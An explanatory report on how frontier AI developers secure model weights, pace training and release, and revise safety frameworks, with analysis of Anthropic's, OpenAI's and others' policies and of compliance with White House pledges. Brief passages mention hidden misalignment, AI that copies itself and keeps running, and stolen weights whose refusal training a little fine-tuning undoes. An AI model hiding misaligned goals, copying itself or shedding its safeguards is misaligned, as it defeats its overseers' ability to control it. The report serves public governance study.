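# Security practices and release pacing at frontier AI developers, and whether voluntary commitments are enough

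## The basic facts about model security, access and release

A few companies train the world's most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which is now the AI division of SpaceX. People in the field call these companies frontier developers and their strongest systems frontier models. The research organisation RAND counts a model as frontier if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models at the time of its development, so the label keeps moving to newer systems.

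Frontier developers compete for customers and for the technical lead. They also mostly decide for themselves how well to guard their models against theft, who may use them, and how fast to train and release new ones. A company that is cautious about any of these can spend money or time that its rivals save. Governments have relied mainly on the companies' promises, although some laws now bind the companies. Can the public rely on promises alone to make competing companies protect powerful AI and pace its development?

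The harms at issue are severe. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies by a group that tests AI models, found that the most common concerns were help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Severe harms in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* include a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

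### Why nobody can undo the theft of a model

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns during training. Together they make up the trained model, so anyone who copies them can run it if they have enough suitable computers. Producing the weights takes an enormous amount of computing, but copying them is an ordinary file transfer.

The theft of a model's weights is permanent. The company still has its own copy, so it may not notice the theft. Even if it does, it can't cancel the stolen copy the way a bank cancels a stolen card, because the copy works without any connection to the company. Police might seize one computer, but nobody could show that no other copies exist.

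Someone who steals a model's weights also avoids most of its safeguards, which are measures that lower the chance of harm from the model. Many safeguards run on the company's servers, outside the model, such as filters on questions and answers, monitoring of accounts, and limits on who may log in. The stolen weights do include the model's training to refuse dangerous requests, but the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, acknowledges that a little further training can undo it, sometimes with only dozens of harmful examples.

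RAND's study counted 38 distinct ways to attack model weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study. The study also introduced security levels 1 to 5, which rate a company's defences by how capable an attacker they can withstand. The attackers range from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states. Fierce Network's *Model weights are the heart of AI's intelligence* lists the settings in which RAND found that weights need protection: training, research, internal deployment, public access through the company's servers, and installation on a customer's own machines. Most of these don't depend on a public release, so a model's weights can be stolen even if the company delays its launch.

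### Published weights and hosted access

Some developers deliberately publish a model's weights so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. The developer can later take down the download page, but, as with stolen weights, existing copies keep working. A company that publishes weights therefore has to assess the model's dangers correctly before release, including dangers that appear only after someone trains it further.

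The alternative is hosted access, where the weights stay on servers that the company controls and users send requests through an app or a programming interface. The company can tighten a filter, close an account or switch the model off. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused access to a model built for long tasks after it failed during limited use by staff in new ways that earlier tests had missed.

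Hosted access makes a mistake easier to correct, but the mistake can still do harm before someone notices it, and switching off the model does not take back the answers it has already given. A rival can also collect those answers and train its own model on them, a practice known as distillation.

### The path from training to general release

Astra, a model OpenAI developed in 2026, is a useful example because the company made several of its decisions about it public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes the general procedure, which divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), gives the details. OpenAI had tightened its requirements during the year, so some steps may not have applied to Astra in this form.

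**Training.** Security decisions start with training because the weights can be stolen as soon as it begins. OpenAI says it encrypts unreleased weights, logs access to them and uses controls such as requiring approval from more than one person. Its frontier training takes place on isolated machines with no internet connection. The company says this is because it cannot yet rely on alignment alone, meaning making a model behave as its developers intend, to prevent harm.

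Developers also make decisions about pace at this stage when they choose whether to start, continue or enlarge a training run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, disclosed a two-week halt to reinforcement learning (training by trial and graded feedback) on the latest models OpenAI meant to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

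**Internal testing.** Staff then measure what the model can do and compare the results with the company's safety framework, its published policy for judging and limiting severe risks. The framework sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company has promised stronger protection. The idea dates to at least 2023, when the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* described companies setting thresholds in advance and being prepared to pause if the matching protections were not in place.

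OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two such levels. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before deployment. One that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026 that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

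OpenAI itself made that finding, a technical judgement with large commercial consequences. Under its Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

**Internal deployment.** Next, after a safety review, employees begin to use the model for real work outside the isolated environment. 日本時事新聞 reports that a model at this stage can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure, and that OpenAI calls the move a major change in risk. The company decides both which employees may use the model and which systems the model may access.

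Developers can use a model internally for weeks or months before a possible public release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. Anthropic made Mythos Preview, a model with advanced abilities relevant to cyberattacks, available internally at least six weeks before announcing it.

**Staged release.** A company can then give the model to selected outsiders first and widen access later. The Frontier Model Forum describes a typical order: a small group of partners under strict monitoring, then verified business customers, then researchers with suitable credentials, and eventually the public. The company watches how people use the model at each stage before opening the next. Some users may get abilities that the public never will. OpenAI, for instance, reserves some for vetted specialists through its Daybreak programme for cyber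 defenders and its Rosalind programme for life scientists.

**General availability.** At public launch, the company publishes a system card, which reports on the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. OpenAI also has outsiders test its most capable models before release. After release, its staff and AI agents search for misuse, including patterns spread across several accounts. Security work also continues, because a widely used model has to run on many machines.

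### Four speeds that people confuse

Pacing means deliberately setting the speed of training or release so that safeguards keep up. A pause is a temporary halt to some or all training, testing or release. People who argue publicly about "slowing down AI" often don't say which of at least four speeds they mean.

| Speed | What it measures | What could slow it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability growth | How quickly the best models anywhere gain new abilities | Joint action by developers, or government action |
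| Training | How soon a company starts, continues or enlarges its training runs | Halting or shrinking a run |
| Internal deployment | How soon, and how widely, a company uses a new model itself | Keeping the model in isolation, or limiting it to fewer staff and systems |
| Public release | How soon outsiders can use the model | Delaying the launch or releasing in stages |

A company that postpones a model's launch looks cautious from outside, but its own engineers may be using the model every day, perhaps to build the next one. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (2026) that safeguards have to cover risky uses out of public view as well as public releases. Outsiders know the exact date of a public release, but they usually learn about internal use only when the company chooses to describe it or a law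 requires it to report.

Capabilities can keep growing when a developer stops training. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, but a pause at one company does not stop its rivals. An existing model can also become more capable without new training as people find better tools and methods for using it. For this reason, OpenAI treats the results of a single round of ability tests as a lower bound on what a model can do.

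The companies have begun to say that they can't manage all four speeds alone. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes pacing as a mix of collective action among developers and government measures that change their incentives. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reports in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that rapid progress in capabilities has outpaced several practices for managing risk, and that risks now emerge earlier, during development itself.

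### From private policy to law

The weakest restraint on a company is a private policy, an internal rule that managers can change without telling anyone. A voluntary commitment is a public promise, such as a published safety framework, that no law enforces as such. It is a stronger restraint because outsiders can check the company's conduct against it. A company that breaks the promise may lose its reputation, some staff or some customers.

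A pledge to a government can be stronger than a company's own policy, because officials can ask difficult questions and threaten to legislate. But it may carry no penalty, and it can be less open than a company's policy. In early August 2026, leading developers agreed with the White House on a voluntary arrangement for government review of frontier models. The administration did not plan to publish the text, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). A further accord followed in September. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump called it "morally binding" and that the White House announced no way to enforce it.

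An outside audit is a check of a company's practices by a body outside the company. A company can invite auditors, or a law can require them. An audit's usefulness depends heavily on what the auditors may see. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announced that four research organisations would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken of "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

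The strongest kind of constraint is a binding rule, a legal duty backed by a penalty, a court order or a regulator's power. Such a rule can cover a company's own promises. California requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, so a company drafts much of the content itself but can break the law by ignoring it. OpenAI now has a Frontier Governance Framework, meant to meet Californian and European rules, and a separate Preparedness Framework, which also covers practices that go beyond what the law requires. Readers therefore have to check which document contains a particular OpenAI promise to know how firm it is.

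Four dates recur in the debate:

- July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI make voluntary commitments to the White House on testing and security, listed in Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023).
- May 2024: at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agree to publish safety frameworks, by METR's count.
- January 2026: California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also known as SB 53, comes into force.
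- 29 September 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia sign the White House accord, as recorded by Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*.

### What kinds of evidence there are

Written policies are the easiest evidence to collect. They show what a company has promised to do and how much discretion it has kept, but not whether it keeps its promises. Compliance scores are better evidence of conduct because they compare promises with what companies visibly did, but they miss good or bad practices that aren't public. Security assessments can estimate how hard it would be to steal a model. The absence of known thefts is weaker evidence, since copying a file leaves the original in place and the theft can go unnoticed.

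Release dates and announced pauses show what a company did, but its reasons are harder to establish. It may delay a model because the model is dangerous or because it isn't ready. Incident reports show how safeguards failed in practice, but they cover only failures that somebody noticed and disclosed.

Theory can explain why a company might drop a sincere promise once a rival pulls ahead, but not how often this will happen. Other industries have decades of self-regulation with known results, which can help answer that question if chemical plants or nuclear power stations are enough like AI developers. Surveys record what staff, experts and the public believe, and staff sometimes know things that outsiders don't. Experience with laws should eventually show whether legal duties change conduct more than promises do, but California's law has been in force for less than a year.

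## What company safety policies promise

Most frontier developers build their safety frameworks on if-then commitments. If a model reaches a capability threshold, the company must have a stated safeguard in place before going further. Anthropic (2026) describes its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as a way to deal with risks that do not exist when the company writes the policy but could appear quickly afterwards.

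Such a commitment needs a threshold, a way to test whether a model has reached it, a safeguard, and a consequence if the safeguard isn't ready. The consequence, usually a halt to training or release, costs the company the most. Without it, a company can miss its own deadline and still continue training or releasing the model.

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model released in September, Anthropic judged, for example, that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, which met the lower of two thresholds. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model did not meet the higher threshold, because it could not replace the rare experts needed to design a new weapon. Anthropic therefore kept the biological safeguards it had used for its previous public model, and offered the version with looser safeguards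 only to vetted users. A judgement that the model met the higher threshold would have called for wider protections.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 applied to the models that existed at the time, and the stricter ASL-3 to more capable ones. The company left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, expecting to define them once it knew more.

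According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic explicitly committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still included a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

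Anthropic hoped that the policy would force its own staff to treat safeguards as a condition of launching, and that rivals would copy it. Both happened to some extent. The company built better filters for dangerous biological and chemical content to meet ASL-3, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

The duty to pause survived every revision up to version 2.2, but Anthropic loosened several of the rules around it:

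- **October 2024, version 2.0.** Anthropic lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. It also downgraded its threshold for AI that can copy itself and keep running without help. Reaching that point would now prompt more testing, where before it had triggered stronger safeguards.
- **March 2025, version 2.1.** Anthropic tightened the policy by adding a threshold for help to state weapons programmes, but it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below.
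- **May 2025, version 2.2.** Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security has to stop. It activated ASL-3 for the first time in the same month.

Anthropic gave a plausible reason for each change. It said, for instance, that frequent deadlines had led to rushed tests and that few employees were in a position to steal a model. But every change except the new threshold for state weapons programmes made the policy easier to comply with, and no outsider had to agree to any of them.

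In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and in one area the tests weren't designed to establish the safety margin the policy called for. Anthropic considered the risk minimal, and the lapses do look minor, but outsiders know about them only because Anthropic chose to publish them.

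### What replaced the duty to pause

Anthropic completely rewrote the policy as version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. Four smaller revisions followed, ending with version 3.4 on 8 July. Anthropic still listed that version as current when it updated its policy page on 2 December.

For each threshold, the new policy lists measures that Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do, and measures that it thinks the whole industry should take. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide measures "unilaterally".

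The two sets differ most at the threshold for automated research, where AI does or dramatically speeds up the work of top research teams. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that any developer that reaches this threshold make a strong argument that even teams backed by leading states could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Meeting this standard would probably require roughly level 4 on RAND's five-level security scale. The developer should also be able to stop malicious insiders, including its chief executive.

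Anthropic's own plan at the same threshold is mostly a list of work to do. It will fund ambitious research projects on security, log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for threats, assess its models' behaviour systematically, and improve its internal attempts to break its own safeguards. The industry column describes how safe the result has to be, so Anthropic could do everything in its own column and still fall short of the security it recommends to everyone.

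A duty to delay does survive in an appendix about competitors, which covers three situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close | Delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
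| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk | Match or exceed those competitors' protection, and delay as needed until it does |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

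The table does not cover a close race in which at least one rival is careless or secretive. People worry most about this case, but Anthropic has no duty to delay in it. The duties it does have depend on "clear" or "strong" evidence about other companies' unreleased models, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack that information.

Anthropic added a statement in version 3.1 of its policy that it may still pause whenever it thinks fit, and in the current text it says it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. If it justifies going ahead largely on the ground that its models add little to the danger other companies already create, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of its directors, must approve the risk assessment. This is an extra check on that argument, but both bodies are part of Anthropic's own structure.

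### The dispute over the broken promise

Anthropic defends the change on the grounds that the danger to the public depends on what all developers do. If one company pauses development to build safeguards while others continue without them, the least careful companies set the pace. The company that paused also loses its ability to study the most advanced models and its influence over the rest of the industry. Anthropic argues that this could make the world less safe.

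Anthropic added practical reasons when it announced version 3.0. It had found thresholds much harder to apply than expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was inconclusive, and by the time such trials finish, more powerful models are available. Governments had also moved slowly. Some protections at the higher levels might be impossible for one company, since RAND had called its own top security level "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would go against the purpose of the policy.

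The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises that many people had relied on in important decisions. An engineer who joined Anthropic because it had promised to pause can't easily take back the years of work. The objection holds even if the new policy is wiser, since people rely on a company's promises because they expect it to keep them when that is inconvenient.

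The old duty had never been absolute, however. A footnote in the 2024 and 2025 versions allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic also had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. But when Anthropic dropped the general duty, it wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

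This timing weakens Anthropic's argument, because the company could have kept the duty and used the exception if a reckless rival appeared. Its best reply is that a promise it expected to break would have misled people more the longer it stood, and that announcing the change early was more honest than dropping the promise in the middle of a crisis. Both points have some force. Still, Anthropic, which did most to popularise the idea of promising to pause, withdrew its own promise after less than two and a half years, before keeping it required a great sacrifice.

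Anthropic has held models back even after dropping the duty. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had paused general release of new advanced models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, nonetheless calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get there first. He does want the industry to slow down, and he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

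### Goals, risk reports and outside review

Anthropic now relies largely on openness instead of the fixed duty. It publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals with target dates, and reports whether it has met them. It calls these "public goals" rather than hard commitments and may change them, though it says it will try not to weaken a goal simply because it can't reach it.

At least one goal was specific enough for outsiders to follow. In February 2026 Anthropic set a target date of 1 January 2027 for building an internal method of finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters. The method was meant to do at least as well as all the outside participants in the company's bug bounty, which pays people for finding such flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met the goal on 6 October, by its own assessment, after comparing an automated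 system with several months of bounty results.

Every three to six months the company also publishes a Risk Report, in which it must explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. Unlike a system card, the report covers all public models, along with internal ones that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than earlier reports covered. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) sets out its argument about misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, as eight numbered claims. One is that severe, hidden misalignment across a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Because the claims are separate, critics can challenge a particular one, which is harder with a general assurance of safety.

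Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who oversees the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. At least 200 employees must receive the full report. Before version 3.4, all staff with regular clearance had to receive it. They now get a lightly redacted version because, Anthropic explained, some material had become too sensitive to share so widely.

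Anthropic must get outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that the company has concluded crosses the automated-research threshold, and the company has removed so much from the public version that readers can't judge its conclusions. Anthropic's own officers, board or trust decide whether it has removed that much. Since April 2026, the trust can also demand a review.

When a review is compulsory, its terms are fairly strong. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve the choice. They receive an almost complete report and have 30 days to comment publicly. They may criticise the company freely but must not reveal confidential information. About once a year, another outside body checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether the resulting decisions were safe.

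### When a company has to decide that it has crossed its own line

The automated-research threshold shows how much a safety policy depends on how the company interprets it. Anthropic counts the threshold as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automated research, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

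Doubling the rate of progress is a demanding standard because gains multiply from year to year. If developers use three times as much computing power in a normal year and their methods become three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold. Two such years give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so doubling the rate means achieving that gain in one year. Making researchers twice as productive would not necessarily be enough.

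Anthropic has revised this threshold since February, when its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) set it at a model that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. In July the company added that the threshold would not count as crossed if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. In May it had also revised the higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons. In February that threshold covered models that could "significantly help" a team with expert support. The new version requires a model to be able to functionally replace scarce experts, which is harder, although it now also counts somewhat smaller catastrophes.

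These changes may well be improvements, since Anthropic was trying to describe something that nobody had measured before. But a company that can redefine a threshold while its models approach it has a lot of freedom. In a later post, *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects any leading developer to change or ignore a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to act if a model is obviously dangerous but technically below it. If he is right, the thresholds are a rough guide to what a company will do, but not much use for holding it to account.

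Outside reviewers tested the July definition within months. Anthropic's August report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by 15 July. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article on Anthropic's filings to investors, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's figures. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the company hadn't crossed the threshold by that date.

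Then, on 10 November, Anthropic told investors it had determined that the threshold was met, based on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. In a system card published a day earlier for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic wrote that the model did not appear to meet the threshold. The statements are compatible because the system card concerns a single model, while the statement to investors concerns the direction of the company's research.

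Under the old design, crossing such a threshold without the matching safeguards would have meant a pause. The current text calls for the research, logging and assessments listed in Anthropic's own column, and the company told investors it was still "evaluating the implications". It isn't clear whether outside review has become compulsory, because that rule applies to a model that crosses the threshold, and Anthropic's finding rests on future models. The appendix on competitors could matter more, because it also covers models that Anthropic will "imminently" develop. But it requires a delay only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no rival is close behind, or strong evidence that all close rivals have the risk under control.

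Readers can't check the finding themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate study of the same question, drew on unusually deep access, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative because, it said, the material could help other developers speed up. That concern is reasonable, and it gives the company the strongest motive to keep secret the facts that bear most on the threshold.

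### How the other companies' texts differ

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. The April 2025 edition applied them to biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, while a Critical model could create new ones. Severe harm meant thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That threshold is far higher than the 50 deaths or $1 billion in OpenAI's separate Frontier Governance Framework.

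OpenAI only partly specified the requirements for its top level, Critical, as Anthropic had done with ASL-4. Under the 2025 policy, OpenAI had to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. The missing requirements became urgent in September 2026, when Astra reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI had announced in August that it would rewrite its safety rules, so the 2025 policy shows what the company originally promised but may not be the rule it follows now.

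OpenAI also allowed itself to lower its requirements if another developer released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to rigorously confirm that this had happened and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. This exception is more precise than Anthropic's appendix, and outsiders would at least learn that OpenAI had used it. But the rival's safeguards might be very weak, so staying stronger than them might require little of OpenAI.

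Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The September 2025 edition of its Frontier Safety Framework covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and automated AI research. It was the most specific of these policies about theft, because it matched thresholds to recommended RAND security levels, from level 2 up to level 4 for the most advanced automated research. However, Google recommended these levels for the whole field and warned that whether it adopted them itself might depend on whether other developers did. Anthropic took a similar position in 2026.

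In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta promised not to release a model it rated High risk and to stop developing one it rated Critical. But a model was Critical only if it would "uniquely" enable one of the framework's catastrophic scenarios, so it might not count if a rival's model already offered the same help. Meta also promised to protect Critical models from theft only as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable.

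xAI took a different approach in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025 and used numbers. It aimed, for example, for its models to answer fewer than one in 20 requests for restricted help with dangerous subjects. Outsiders can check a figure like this more easily than a phrase such as "significantly help". But it measures how often a model refuses, not how much damage it could do when someone gets past the refusal.

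The table below uses the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy and the 2025 versions of the other companies' policies. Companies revise these policies often, so readers who rely on a particular clause should check the version now in effect.

| Company | Main thresholds | Security promised | Who decides | Who checks | Can the company change the rule alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Known and new biological or chemical weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | ASL-3 or better for weapons risks; security research at the automated-research threshold, with RAND level 4 only a recommendation to the industry | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; board and trust in some cases | Staff; an annual outside check of procedure; outside reviewers of Risk Reports in limited cases | Yes, with board approval after consulting the trust |
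| OpenAI | High and Critical levels for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and self-improvement | Stronger controls at High; a halt at Critical until it has specified controls | Company leaders, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | A board committee; outside testers when OpenAI chooses | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Critical capability levels for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and automated research | Recommended RAND levels 2 to 4, depending on the threshold | Google's internal governance bodies | Mainly internal reviewers | Yes |
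| Meta | High and Critical risk from cyberattacks and from chemical or biological weapons | Access for small teams only; protection from theft as far as practicable | Senior managers | Mainly internal reviewers, with advice from outside experts | Yes |
| xAI | Test scores for misuse and loss of control | Enough to stop a motivated attacker who is not backed by a state | xAI staff responsible for each risk | Outside testers or agencies if xAI invites them | Yes |

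The last column has the same answer in every row, although changes are harder to make at some companies than at others. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must propose a change and the board must approve it. The company must publish the new text and a record of the differences by the day the change takes effect. The trust has a right to be consulted but cannot veto the change. California requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, but that doesn't necessarily make the Responsible Scaling Policy harder to change, because Anthropic, like OpenAI, addresses its legal duties mainly in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic can therefore rewrite much of the policy without changing the document it wrote for regulators.

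## How far companies kept their earlier pledges to governments

A company can rewrite its own safety policy but not a pledge it signed with its rivals and a government, so outsiders can compare the pledge with what the company does later. Researchers and campaigners have done this for the pledges made to the White House in 2023 and at the Seoul summit in 2024.

### The White House pledges

Seven companies made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until laws covered the same subjects, but they did not have to report on their progress.

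In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the wording of the pledges. The commitment on model weights, for example, became three indicators: whether the company keeps the weights in a secure environment, whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to staff who need the weights for their jobs.

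A company earned a point if its own public documents, published by 31 December 2024, showed that it met the indicator. The researchers ignored leaks and press reports, so a company could raise its score by publishing more. Two researchers independently judged all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Vague wording in the pledges caused much of the disagreement.

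The sixteen companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with four points (13%), although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The table shows the average and the scores of four frontier developers.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
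|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack own models to find dangers and flaws | 3 | 35% | 100% | 100% | 67% | 67% |
| Share information about risks | 4 | 53% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| Protect model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% | 67% | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Mark AI-generated sound and images | 4 | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
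| Report publicly on models | 7 | 64% | 71% | 100% | 86% | 71% |
| Research risks to society | 4 | 55% | 75% | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | 67% | 0% | 67% | 67% |

The overall scores mix very different things. Anthropic finished one point behind OpenAI and earned nothing in the last row, which covers work such as teaching students and workers about AI. On the twelve indicators in the first four rows, the two companies tied with 11 points each, while Google had 7 and Meta had 6. The 92% for marking AI-generated content is also inflated, because eight companies, including Anthropic, had no models that produce sound or images and received the points automatically.

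Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government. Both had signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. Other companies sold services to the government or testified to Congress, but Wang and colleagues found no sign that they regularly shared non-public information about their models' risks.

A high score doesn't show that the pledge changed what a company does. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%, though both groups had more than fifteen months to act. The researchers suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices were already closer to the pledges, in which case some companies were partly promising to do what they already did.

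### Why a zero for security does not mean no security

Companies did worst on protecting model weights. They earned 8 of 48 possible points (three indicators for each of sixteen companies), which is the 17% in the paper's summary. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI earned two points each, Amazon and Google earned one each, and the other eleven companies earned none.

The paper's detailed results give 23% instead. There, Palantir, a data-analysis company, gets all three points because the researchers did not consider it a frontier developer. This brings the total to 11 points out of 48, and only ten companies have a zero. The lower figure is the better measure of public evidence, since no documents support Palantir's three points. The overall average rounds to 53% either way.

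Neither figure is a good measure of frontier developers in particular, because the signatories included companies such as Adobe and Salesforce, whose main business is not building frontier models. Members of the Frontier Model Forum earned all 8 points. The six members could have earned 18 between them, so their average was 44%, which is still low but much better than 17%.

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Google got no point for securing its model weights because it had published nothing about how it protected those of its Gemini models. This does not show that Google left them unprotected. Meta had said that it intended to detect insider threats, but it had not shown that it was doing so. Anthropic described tools for controlling access in its policy but did not specifically say that they restricted access to the weights, so it missed a point.

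Some of this secrecy is reasonable. Knowing which systems hold the weights, who can approve a transfer and what sets off an alarm would help a thief. A company may also have given the details to officials in confidence. The companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, so silence about security did not in itself break the pledge.

A company can reveal that it has a defence without explaining how to defeat it. OpenAI named the internal service that controls access to its weights, and Anthropic disclosed that it required two people to approve certain actions and had an insider-risk programme. For each of the three security indicators, at least one developer published enough to earn the point, so the companies that scored zero could probably have said more at little risk. A point shows only that a company described a defence, though,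 not that the defence would stop a capable thief.

### What a better pledge would look like

Wang and colleagues propose three tests for future commitments.

- **Precise.** A pledge should state its goal and what evidence would show that a company has met it. The White House text asked companies to protect children, without saying how. Meta earned that point for working with child-protection groups, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.
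- **Targeted.** A pledge should fit the company that signs it. A promise to guard model weights means little from a company that hardly develops models. The original July 2023 text also covered only models more powerful than any then available, so on a strict reading some signatories may have owed very little.
- **Verifiable.** The public should be able to check what a company did. The researchers suggest a report six months after signing, which should make clear what the company changed because of the pledge.

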